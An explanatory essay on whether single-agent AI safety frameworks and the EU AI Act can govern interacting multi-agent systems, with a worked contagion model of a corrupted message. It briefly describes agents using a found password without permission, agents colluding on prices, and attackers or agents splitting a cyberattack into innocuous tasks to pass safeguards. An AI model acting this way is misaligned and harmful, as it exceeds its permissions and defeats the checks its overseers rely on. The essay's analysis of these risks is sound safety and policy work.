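# Do Single-Agent Safety Frameworks Suffice for Multi-Agent AI Systems?

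## How AI is assessed one system at a time, and what changes when agents interact

An AI safety framework is a set of rules for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to use, and on what conditions. Legislatures write some, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and AI developers write others for their own models. Nearly all assess a single model or system. For example, a regulator considers what a product is for, or a laboratory tests what a model can do. Companies now also use AI systems in groups, where one program assigns tasks to another, negotiates with another firm's program, or competes with strangers' programs for the same resource. Some harms in these groups depend on how the programs are connected. Researchers, regulators and developers disagree about whether frameworks for single systems can catch those harms.

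### Two objects of regulation

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. According to one of the Act's recitals, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. A customer-service chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with instructions, a chat window and access to customers'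 orders.

The line between an AI model and an AI system is less clear in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, found that this ambiguity makes it hard to determine which company owes which duty and whether a modification changes the model or only the software around it.

The Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system professionally. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A deployer can take on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use.

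### Four risk levels

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk for AI systems. Most of the examples below come from that page, but the chatbot and spam filter come from an announcement by the European Commission (2024).

| Risk level | Example | Consequence | In application from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Ban | February 2025 for eight practices; 2 December 2026 for a ninth, generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
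| High | CV-sorting software; AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Risk mitigation, data quality, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Limited | Chatbot | Users must learn that they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filter | No obligations | n/a |

Most of the Act's demands on AI systems apply to those classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can fall into this class. The first is that it is a safety component of a product under certain EU product-safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is that its use is listed in *Annex III*, which, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure,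 education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Nearly every entry begins with "AI systems intended to be used". Listed systems that pose no significant risk can be exempt, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The assessment depends heavily on a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider makes the assessment and national authorities supervise it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of that purpose if a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them. A line in the terms of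 service would not be enough to rule out those uses. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final.

Classification under the Act starts from what a provider intends a system to do, so a restaurant-booking assistant whose purpose doesn't change stays at the same risk level whether one copy runs or a million do. Purpose remains the starting point even though the Act has some wording on interaction between systems, and the law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole.

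No provider has to meet the high-risk duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III list and a year later for products. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed both dates to those in the table through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The regulation also removes machinery from the products to which the full high-risk rules apply directly, and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law instead. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The law firm White & Case points out in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay does not extend to the transparency duties.

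The AI Office, part of the Commission, has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products that contain them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). According to the US International Trade Administration's summary of the rules, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, test it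 adversarially (try to make it misbehave), track and report serious incidents, and keep it secure.

Supervision also depends on which companies provide the system and its model. The AI Office generally supervises a system when one corporate group provides both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, while national authorities supervise most others. Two chatbots that run on the same model and interact every day may therefore have different supervisors.

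### How a model evaluation works

A model evaluation is an experiment that informs a decision. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into company networks. Evaluators first need a task with a clear test of success, so they build a practice network, hide a file in it, and count an attempt as successful if the model retrieves the file. Then they give the model tools, such as a command line and a code editor, and a limit on time or steps. A model that can only write text will fail at tasks it could easily do with a command line, so a test with inadequate tools understates the danger.

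The model then attempts the task many times, and the evaluators compute a score. The simplest score is the share of attempts that succeed. To compare models, METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a human professional would need. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, reproduce METR's results for an 80 per cent success rate and caution that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, where errors surface quickly and a program can check the output. Finally, the score is compared with a threshold, ideally one that the developer fixed before seeing any results. The developer can release a model that scores below the threshold with ordinary safeguards, but adds protections or withholds the model if it scores above.

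The break-in test measures *capability*. Evaluators tell the model to try as hard as it can and check whether it succeeds. A *propensity* test measures what a model tends to do when nobody asks for harm. For example, evaluators might give it an ordinary office task, leave a colleague's password in a file it will come across, and count how often it uses the password without permission.

Capability and propensity tests support different conclusions. If a well-equipped model cannot do something after serious effort, that is a reason to expect it to fail in many circumstances. A clean record in propensity tests generalises less reliably, even for a model acting alone. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean runs therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence,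 a misbehaviour rate above roughly 0.3 per cent, but only for situations like the ones in the test. If those runs involved only scripted users, the bound does not cover how the model would respond to whatever another company's agent might send it.

A *company safety framework* turns such results into policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. The developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, sets a threshold for each, and commits to particular safeguards once a model crosses it. These might be stronger filters on what users can ask, tighter security around the model's files, or a delay to release. The developer then judges whether that one model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to deploy.

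### Agents, groups and topology

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans, uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Reid and colleagues describe its core as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The language model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back. Such an agent, which contains a model, fits the AI Act's definition of an AI system, though Article 3 does not define agents separately.

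Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a restaurant table for four on Friday. The agent checks the user's calendar, holds tables at three suitable restaurants while the friends decide, and cancels two of them on Friday afternoon. Tested alone, it would appear competent and harmless. But if a thousand people in one town each use a copy of this agent, three thousand tables are on hold by Thursday and every restaurant looks full. People who try to book late find nothing and stay at home, and many tables stand empty on Friday night, even though none of the agents has malfunctioned or broken a rule.

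The thousand assistants form a *multi-agent system*, which means two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. The assistants affect one another through the tables, even if they exchange no messages. *Deployment topology* means which agents can affect which others, through which channels and shared resources, and in what numbers. If the same thousand assistants were spread over a hundred towns, the problem would largely disappear with no change to their code. The empty tables are a small example of *harm from interaction*, which is harm that depends on how several AI systems affect one another and may not appear when each is examined alone.

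### Three ways for a group to fail

The most widely used classification of such harms comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation technical report with more than 40 contributors. They criticize developers for building and testing AI systems "in isolation" although those systems will soon interact. They exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, and sort the rest by the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

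*Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. For example, two assistants working for the same couple might book different restaurants. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another copy on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. Copies without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40, or 77.5 per cent. The models are now very old and the researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate does not indicate how often such failures would occur in real traffic. But each rule works when everyone follows it, and the problem arises only when the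 two are combined.

*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but are not completely opposed. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Wars, lawsuits and the restaurant holds are all examples. The diners as a group would do better if every assistant held one table, but each assistant serves its own user better by holding three. Making each assistant more faithful to its user does not help, because the assistants fill the booking system with extra holds in order to serve their users.

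*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, especially in markets. If a town's restaurants let AI agents set their prices, the agents might learn to keep prices high together without any owner telling them to. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But conflict and collusion stem from the agents' goals, so more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

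Any of these failures can arise through seven risk factors, which the authors describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive:

- **Information asymmetries.** Agents hold private information, which can lead to miscoordination, deception or conflict.
- **Network effects.** A small change in the agents, or in the links between them, can greatly change what the whole group does. Errors can also travel from agent to agent.
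- **Selection pressures.** Competition and repeated rounds of training can favour agents with undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics.** Agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops. The authors' example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid automated trading.
- **Commitment and trust.** Agents that cannot make credible promises miss deals that would benefit both sides, while the power to make binding commitments also makes threats more effective.
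- **Emergent agency.** A collection of agents can show goals or capabilities that no member has.
- **Multi-agent security.** Groups open up new kinds of attack, such as a swarm of agents that strike together, or a breach that spreads from one agent to the next.

When the classification appeared in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation conceded in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The classification described what could go wrong, and how much of that has since been observed is a separate, empirical question.

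### Who governs the group

Groups of agents also differ in how much control a common authority has over them. Reid and colleagues, in work for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. In a *singular* setting, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In a *federated* setting, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them can control all the agents alone. In an *open* setting, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

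The booking assistants could belong to any of these. One company might run them all and could cap the number of holds itself. Several companies might connect their assistants to a common booking platform, whose members would have to agree on a cap. Or the assistants might come from dozens of unrelated developers and book through each restaurant's own website. Then nobody could cap them all, and perhaps nobody could even see the holds piling up. The agents, the tables and the harm are the same in all three cases, which differ only in who could notice and intervene.

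The central question is whether safety assessments of individual agents can support a judgement about the group they form. Some writers treat this as settled. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) introduces multi-agent risks as the product of dynamics that "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence and not just a definition. Suppose every agent in a group has already been assessed, whether by a risk classification under the AI Act or by a model evaluation it passed, and someone then connects the agents in a particular topology. Judging the group safe would mean judging that harm from these agents, connected in this way, will stay below some acceptable level. The individual assessments might be enough to justify that judgement, might justify it only together with further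 evidence about the connections, or might have little bearing on it.

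## Three answers: sufficient, extendable, or aimed at the wrong unit

Published answers fall roughly into three camps. On the *sufficiency view*, existing frameworks can keep groups of agents acceptably safe if authorities and developers apply them properly. On the *extension view*, the frameworks are sound but lack some pieces, such as tests of whole groups. On the *environment view*, the frameworks focus on the wrong unit, because much of the harm depends on the setting that agents share, and someone has to govern that setting too. All three camps want individual agents to be safe, but they disagree about how much that achieves.

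### Existing frameworks suffice if applied properly

Hardly anyone defends the whole view that single-agent safety frameworks suffice for groups of agents. The European Commission comes closest, and various researchers and commentators hold single parts of the view. Together, these parts make a better case than you would expect from how few people defend the whole.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act "regulates AI systems, not architectural patterns". Lawmakers defined a system by what it does so that they would not have to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changed. Suppose an insurer buys a claims-processing product in which one agent reads the forms, another checks the policy and a third approves the payment. Because the vendor sells all three together, they form one AI system with one provider, who is responsible for how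 they work in combination. The European Commission's official question-and-answer page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, notes that people sometimes call such configurations of several agents "agentic AI".

The Commission's position on agents has become more definite over time. In November 2025, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave preliminary views that left open whether agents always count as AI systems, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do autonomously. Virkkunen has also said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*. By May 2026, the law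 firm ECIJA was telling clients that the Act fully covers AI agents, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), where "brokers" means agents and "RIA" means the Act.

But a booking assistant can be an AI system under the Act without anyone having to assess what it does in combination with assistants from thirty other companies. The insurer's product has one provider who can examine all three agents, while a group of agents from unrelated parties has no such provider.

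In addition to the definition, the Commission points out that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, and that providers of such models already have to consider agentic use when they manage risk. But it also describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and the AI Office is still watching how the technology develops. The Commission's judgement that the current rules are sufficient is therefore provisional.

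Other laws cover some of what the AI Act does not. The Commission wrote, in a statement published by the European Parliament (2026), that EU financial rules on matters such as consumer protection, market integrity and operational resilience "already provide a robust and technology neutral framework". The AI Act adds safeguards for two financial uses that it classes as high-risk. The Commission must also review the high-risk list every year and can amend it if evidence of new risks appears.

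Finance is this camp's best example. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, whichever trader or algorithm caused the movement, so financial regulators already deal with programs that react to one another. But most places where agents will interact have no comparable supervisor. Trading halts are also rules for the marketplace, so their success supports the case for governing shared environments at least as much as it supports this camp's position.

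The sufficiency view also includes a claim that doesn't depend on law, that better agents make better groups. In a forum discussion titled *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, a commenter considers a swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter knows of no group dynamic that caused the attack and attributes it to "just what each individual wanted". On this account, every agent put its goal ahead of obeying the law or avoiding damage. If so, a propensity test on one agent would have examined the right unit, and training better agents would have removed the problem. Another participant thinks that swarms have properties of their own and that it is important to be able to predict them.

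Some specialists share part of this confidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. One comment was that "proper controls on deployed AI systems" can mitigate cyberattacks by coordinated agents. Another was that multi-agent systems are less a separate risk than a catalyst for other risks. On that view, a regulator who already controls the underlying risks has most of the tools needed.

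The argument from better agents works for harms in which at least one agent does something wrong by itself. It works less well for the empty restaurants, where every assistant behaves well by its user's standards. A defender could reply that a truly good assistant would consider the other diners and hold only one table. Perhaps it would, but evaluators would then have to test the assistant in a crowded town, which is close to what the extension camp is asking for.

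Defenders can also argue that new rules would be premature. The most careful statement of this objection is in *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI that rejects it. The paper proposes several kinds of governance beyond the model and lists possible objections: duties on whole organisations can turn into box-ticking, the firms that build products on top of models are numerous and varied, and spreading regulators' effort over many new targets too early could produce an inefficient patchwork. Critics might add that the model remains the best place to intervene, since the most impressive multi-step systems so far all used models at or near the frontier.

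Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. Strict enforcement would therefore keep some of the most worrying agents off the EU market without any new law, though only those in the high-risk class and only once the postponed duties begin. Enforcement also needs staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the AI Office had about 125 in late 2025 for all its work. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models wanted 200 for carrying out the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. If good enforcement is unlikely, there is less reason to rely on existing rules being "applied properly".

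### The frameworks are sound but incomplete

People who hold the extension view accept the basic design of classifying systems, testing models, setting thresholds and reporting incidents. They think no step fully covers interactions between agents, but that regulators and developers can fill the gaps one at a time.

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the most persistent advocate of this view, and its 2025 report on multi-agent risks contains the core reasoning. Hammond and colleagues observe that a minor flaw may be tolerable in one agent but compound across many, especially when the agents' outputs feed back into one another, and that inspecting a single agent might not reveal the problem. They add that developers usually test for weaknesses before release by attacking their own systems as a malicious human user would. Few of these tests use another company's agent as the attacker or target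 the messages that pass between agents.

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), two of the Foundation's staff, put the point more sharply in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*. They call it "a false assurance" to infer that a group is safe because each agent passed its own evaluation. In their example, agents that were each deemed safe could carry out a cyberattack by dividing it into innocuous-looking tasks. They welcome the Code of Practice as "a promising start" because it acknowledges risks from interaction, but think it is only part of what is needed. They compare agents to ships, which need tracking, traffic rules and accident reports in addition to being seaworthy.

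The extension view adds to single-agent frameworks without replacing them, just as traffic rules for ships were added to hull inspections. Its best-known slogan comes from *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* by the Gradient Institute, the Australian research body where Reid and colleagues work: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." This leaves open that safe agents might form safe groups nearly all the time. To justify the extra work, the view's supporters must show that the exceptions are common or serious.

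#### Reports with more than one cause

The most concrete proposal concerns Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidelines on reporting assume each incident involves one system, one failure and one cause. When German petrol stations' pricing algorithms began to react to one another, prices rose although nobody had arranged it. Each provider could have checked its own algorithm, found it working as designed, and concluded that it had nothing to report.

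They ask for three changes to the guidelines. The guidelines should recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems, and they should include harm that accumulates over many small events, even when it is not physical. They should also give outsiders, such as users, researchers and whistleblowers, a confidential way to report, because in a diffuse incident there may be no single provider with a reason to come forward.

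Their examples do not all support the same change. They cite an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its operation into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude model. The harm built up over many tasks, but human attackers designed the division, so the case is better evidence for counting cumulative harm than for counting interaction between agents.

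The forms also bear on the complaint that new rules would run ahead of the evidence, because incident reports are one of the main ways regulators learn how often something goes wrong. If providers cannot record a harm with several causes, regulators will see few such harms, and their apparent rarity will look like a reason to do nothing. Better reporting is less burdensome than new duties on agents, and people who think single-agent frameworks suffice could support it without giving up their view.

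Even with better forms, the causes of an incident would be hard to find. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers have to report an incident only when they can establish a causal link to their system. But a harmful outcome may depend on the model, the tools, the deployment settings and several companies' products, with each company holding part of the record. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the result or full responsibility for it.

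#### Guidance and standards

Nannini and colleagues also belong in this camp, even though their reading of the Act supports the sufficiency view. They think the Act addresses the risks of agents in principle but that providers still do not know what to do in practice. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents, on autonomous use of tools or on behaviour that changes after release. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, but Nannini and colleagues quote a warning from The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Part of the problem is that security researchers produced their detailed catalogues of attacks on agents too late for the drafting round of the cybersecurity standard.

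In the meantime, Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with an inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is a sensible way to move from single systems to groups, but it covers only what the provider can know about. The provider of a booking assistant could list the booking platform but not the thousand other assistants that will be using it, because it has no way of knowing about them.

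#### Tests of groups

Goemans and colleagues give the argument for testing groups of models. They note that current governance treats a model's abilities as fixed mainly by its training, but abilities also grow when a user gives the model more computing time, builds better software around it, or combines several copies. Once many models are in use, their interactions can also create what Goemans and colleagues call a "collective capability", which nobody can predict by studying one model. They also worry about monoculture, where a subtle flaw in one popular model appears at once everywhere the model is used.

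They consider company safety frameworks "robust, to an extent" to increasingly agentic models, but they expect miscoordination, conflict and collusion that evaluators cannot assess by looking at one model in isolation. The first remedy they name is better multi-agent evaluation. They want to complement governance of the model rather than replace it.

Goemans and colleagues respond to the charge of being premature by arguing that waiting until the present approach has demonstrably failed would leave everyone unprepared. They concede that some of their proposals may prove impossible. Their argument justifies research, trial evaluations and planning. It is much less persuasive as a case for binding duties now, and they don't use it that way.

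International bodies have started to adopt the extension view in outline. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Nine would make sense for an agent working alone, such as giving it only the access it needs, keeping records of its actions and being able to stop it. The other is "multi-agent stability". The report describes risk management for multi-agent systems as still an area of research, so there is no method yet for meeting this principle.

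### The shared environment has to be governed too

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the environment view with an imagined fleet of a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a full catch. The ninety captains did the right thing and lost a day's income, so fewer may turn back next time. Training those ninety more carefully would not change this, but a harbourmaster, a fine, or a reputation that follows the other ten would.

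Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face the same problem with none of those restraints, in what they call a "digital state of nature". The phrase comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a common authority live in constant strife. They define *unruly swarms* as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict even when each agent is aligned (made to act on human values or intentions). They expect such swarms for two reasons. First, aligned agents do not necessarily form an aligned collective. Second, no real environment will contain only aligned agents, because some will serve other interests, some will have gone wrong, and people will deliberately build some without safeguards.

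Their second reason is the stronger one because it holds even if every evaluation is accurate and every agent that passes is harmless in any group. The framework would still have no control over agents that nobody submits for assessment.

Bariach and Law write that "training safe agents remains, of course, essential" and that an ecosystem with safer agents is more likely to be safe overall, but they want people to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives that govern interaction. Their picture of a state of nature is exaggerated in one respect. An agent may feel no shame and pay no fine, but the company that runs it can be sued, fined or shut out of a market, so existing law does reach agents through the companies that run them. It does so poorly when nobody can tell which company ran the agent.

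#### Abilities that no single agent has

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering capability. The Google DeepMind paper defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as one powerful model from one developer, who can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it could also arrive as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills, in which no single agent is generally intelligent.

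They illustrate the mechanism with a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides it up. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from those documents, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the summary. Together the agents can do financial analysis that none of them could do alone. They expect economics to favour such groups, because a large general model costs too much for most tasks and businesses will often prefer a cheaper specialist.

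This directly challenges company safety frameworks. If several models each score below a capability threshold but would score above it in combination, no framework's safeguards apply. Tomašev and colleagues add that there might be no clear moment when such a system arrives. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no single member could solve, across a wide enough range of subjects.

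Tomašev and colleagues propose a remedy with four layers: rules for the market in which agents deal with one another, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and law and regulation. Existing frameworks mostly belong to the second layer. They keep that layer and say that the market's rules will only work if individual agents meet the standards. They also suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AGI, since people can observe transactions between agents more readily than reasoning inside a model.

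They acknowledge the difficulties. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones, which is the same problem the fishing boats face. An agent market is also useful only if it can affect the outside world, and every channel that allows this can also let harm spread. Finally, their framework is meant for a future, large-scale network of agents rather than present conditions, and some of their argument depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

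Nobody designs such a market on the default path described in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others. The paper distinguishes agent economies by whether people create them on purpose or they emerge on their own, and by how easily activity crosses into the human economy. The default is an economy that emerges on its own and has no boundary, which means that AI agents take part in the existing economy. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli finds it alarming that nobody seems to be in charge of this. Baronchelli writes that asking whether one model behaves well still matters but is "the wrong size for this world". Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would prefer an arrangement like that of markets, where different institutions hold different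 powers.

#### Overlaps between the camps

Gardhouse and colleagues make the fullest legal case for the environment view. They call the AI Act "artifact-centric" because it regulates models and systems as if each had a clear boundary, a fairly stable level of risk and an identifiable responsible party. An agent's risk changes when someone gives it a new tool or permission, but the legal duties attached to it may stay the same. They recommend that regulators look to the environments where agents operate, and then to the areas of law that already structure those environments, including contract law, tort law (the law of compensation for harm) and financial regulation.

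That last step shows how close the camps can come. The Commission cites financial law as a reason current rules are adequate, while Gardhouse and colleagues cite the same body of law as a model for governing shared environments. They disagree about how much of the rest of the economy has comparable rules. The camps also share at least one author, Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote both *Position* and *Distributional AGI Safety*.

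Some of the disagreement disappears once writers specify who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues argue that which controls are available, and who can apply them, depends on whether the setting is singular, federated or open. Where one company runs every agent, extending its existing safety process may be enough. In an open setting, a company can test only its own part, and the useful controls lie increasingly in shared infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify risks that no existing actor can control. The extension view therefore looks strongest inside one organisation and the environment view on the open internet, while the sufficiency view needs either a single responsible provider or a sector with strong market rules.

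### The International AI Safety Report on interacting agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 and backed by more than 30 countries, is the closest thing to a neutral assessment. It treats interacting agents mainly as a reliability problem, and lists miscoordination, conflict and undesired collusion as failures that multi-agent systems add to those of single agents. As a documented example of conflict, it cites agents that mismanaged a shared resource because their individual incentives were at odds with the common good.

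They also describe two ways that several agents can fail together. In a literature review system, a lead agent might divide the question among specialists who work in parallel. This saves time, but an early error can spread to other agents and grow. Even without exchanging messages, agents that share the same underlying model or tools may all fail in the same way at the same time, so a second such agent is a poor check on the first.

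The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", though the risks may grow as multi-agent systems become more common. Researchers studied groups of software agents for decades before language models existed, but it is unclear how far their results apply to today's agents. Evaluations of agents are few and do not follow a common standard. Some problems may appear only in real use, so testing before release is inadequate by itself.

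The assessment offers each camp some support. Limited evidence favours those who want to wait. The lack of standard evaluations favours those who want to extend the frameworks, as does the suggestion that monitoring agents' interactions would improve oversight. The contributors warn that assigning liability is especially hard with several agents, because it may be difficult to establish when and how a failure occurred. That difficulty is a large part of the worry about open environments. The assessment predates the incidents of mid-2026, so its verdict on deployed systems reflects conditions at the start of that year.

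### Where the three answers part

The camps could resolve much of their dispute by settling a handful of questions, some factual and some practical:

1. When does safety carry over from the parts to the whole? The sufficiency view needs it to do so in most of the arrangements that people actually build.
2. In experiments, do groups of agents cause harm that tests of each member would have missed, and does the harm shrink as agents become more capable? If better agents fix most of it, extra rules for groups have less to do.
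3. In the major incidents of 2026, such as the one at OpenAI in July, did the cause lie in what each agent was disposed to do, or in how the agents affected one another?
4. Do the AI Act's risk levels reach harm that arises between systems with different purposes and providers?
5. Do the rules for general-purpose models, and developers' own safety frameworks, oblige anyone to examine groups? An obligation to consider "agentic use" might or might not include other companies' agents.
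6. Can a test of a group tell evaluators much about the groups that will form after release, when they cannot know who the other members will be? The extension view depends heavily on this.
7. If nobody controls all the agents, who is able to notice a developing harm and stop it?

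## Whether safe agents add up to a safe system

Testing each agent separately can sometimes support a valid conclusion about the harm the agents will cause together. Whether it does depends on what the test scores measure and on how many ways of connecting the agents the conclusion has to cover.

### When scores for the parts are enough

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of n agents, T the topology that connects them, and H(T) the expected harm from the resulting group. Let h be the most harm that a regulator or company would accept. Single-agent evaluation is enough if some bound B, calculated from the scores alone, satisfies

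H(T) ≤ B(s₁, …, sₙ) ≤ h for every allowed topology T.

It must be possible to calculate an upper limit on the group's harm from the agents' scores alone, without knowing which agents are connected, and that limit must be low enough. The same condition applies if the "score" is a risk level under the AI Act.

The bound must hold for "every allowed topology", so its scope depends on which connections are allowed. A company that permits only one arrangement needs a bound for that one, but if agents may connect to anything, the bound has to cover arrangements that nobody has thought of yet. Evaluators can therefore meet the condition with stronger evidence about each agent, tighter limits on connections, or both.

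The condition fails if two permitted groups have identical scores but only one is acceptably safe, because no formula that uses only the scores can tell them apart. One such pair is enough to show that the condition does not hold in general, though it does not show how often the condition holds in practice.

### The same score in two networks

Suppose a corrupted message, such as a false notice that a supplier has changed its bank account, enters a large network of AI agents. Each agent has k contacts, picked at random from the whole network, and can send messages only to them. In tests, an agent that receives the message forwards it to each contact with probability p = 0.2, independently of the others. It does this only the first time the message arrives.

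The mean number of onward cases per affected agent is R = k × p. With 3 contacts, R is 0.6, so each generation of affected agents is on average 0.6 times as large as the last. The expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 agents.

With 8 contacts, R is 1.6 and each early generation is on average larger than the last. The message may still die out by luck. Let q be the probability that it does. For each of the 8 contacts, either the agent does not forward the message (probability 0.8), or it does and the branch that starts there dies out (probability 0.2q). So

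q = (0.8 + 0.2q)^8,

which gives q ≈ 0.30. A large outbreak follows in the other 70 per cent of cases. To find the share S of the network that it reaches, consider an agent that escapes. None of the affected agents that have it as a contact can have forwarded the message to it, and in a large network the probability of that is e^(−RS). So

S = 1 − e^(−RS),

which gives S ≈ 0.64 when R is 1.6. The table adds two networks in between. The agents' test score is 0.2 in every row.

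| Contacts per agent | Mean onward cases, R | Result of one corrupted message |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | About 2.5 agents affected on average |
| 4 | 0.8 | About 5 agents affected on average |
| 6 | 1.2 | 37% chance of a large outbreak, reaching about 31% of agents |
| 8 | 1.6 | 70% chance of a large outbreak, reaching about 64% of agents |

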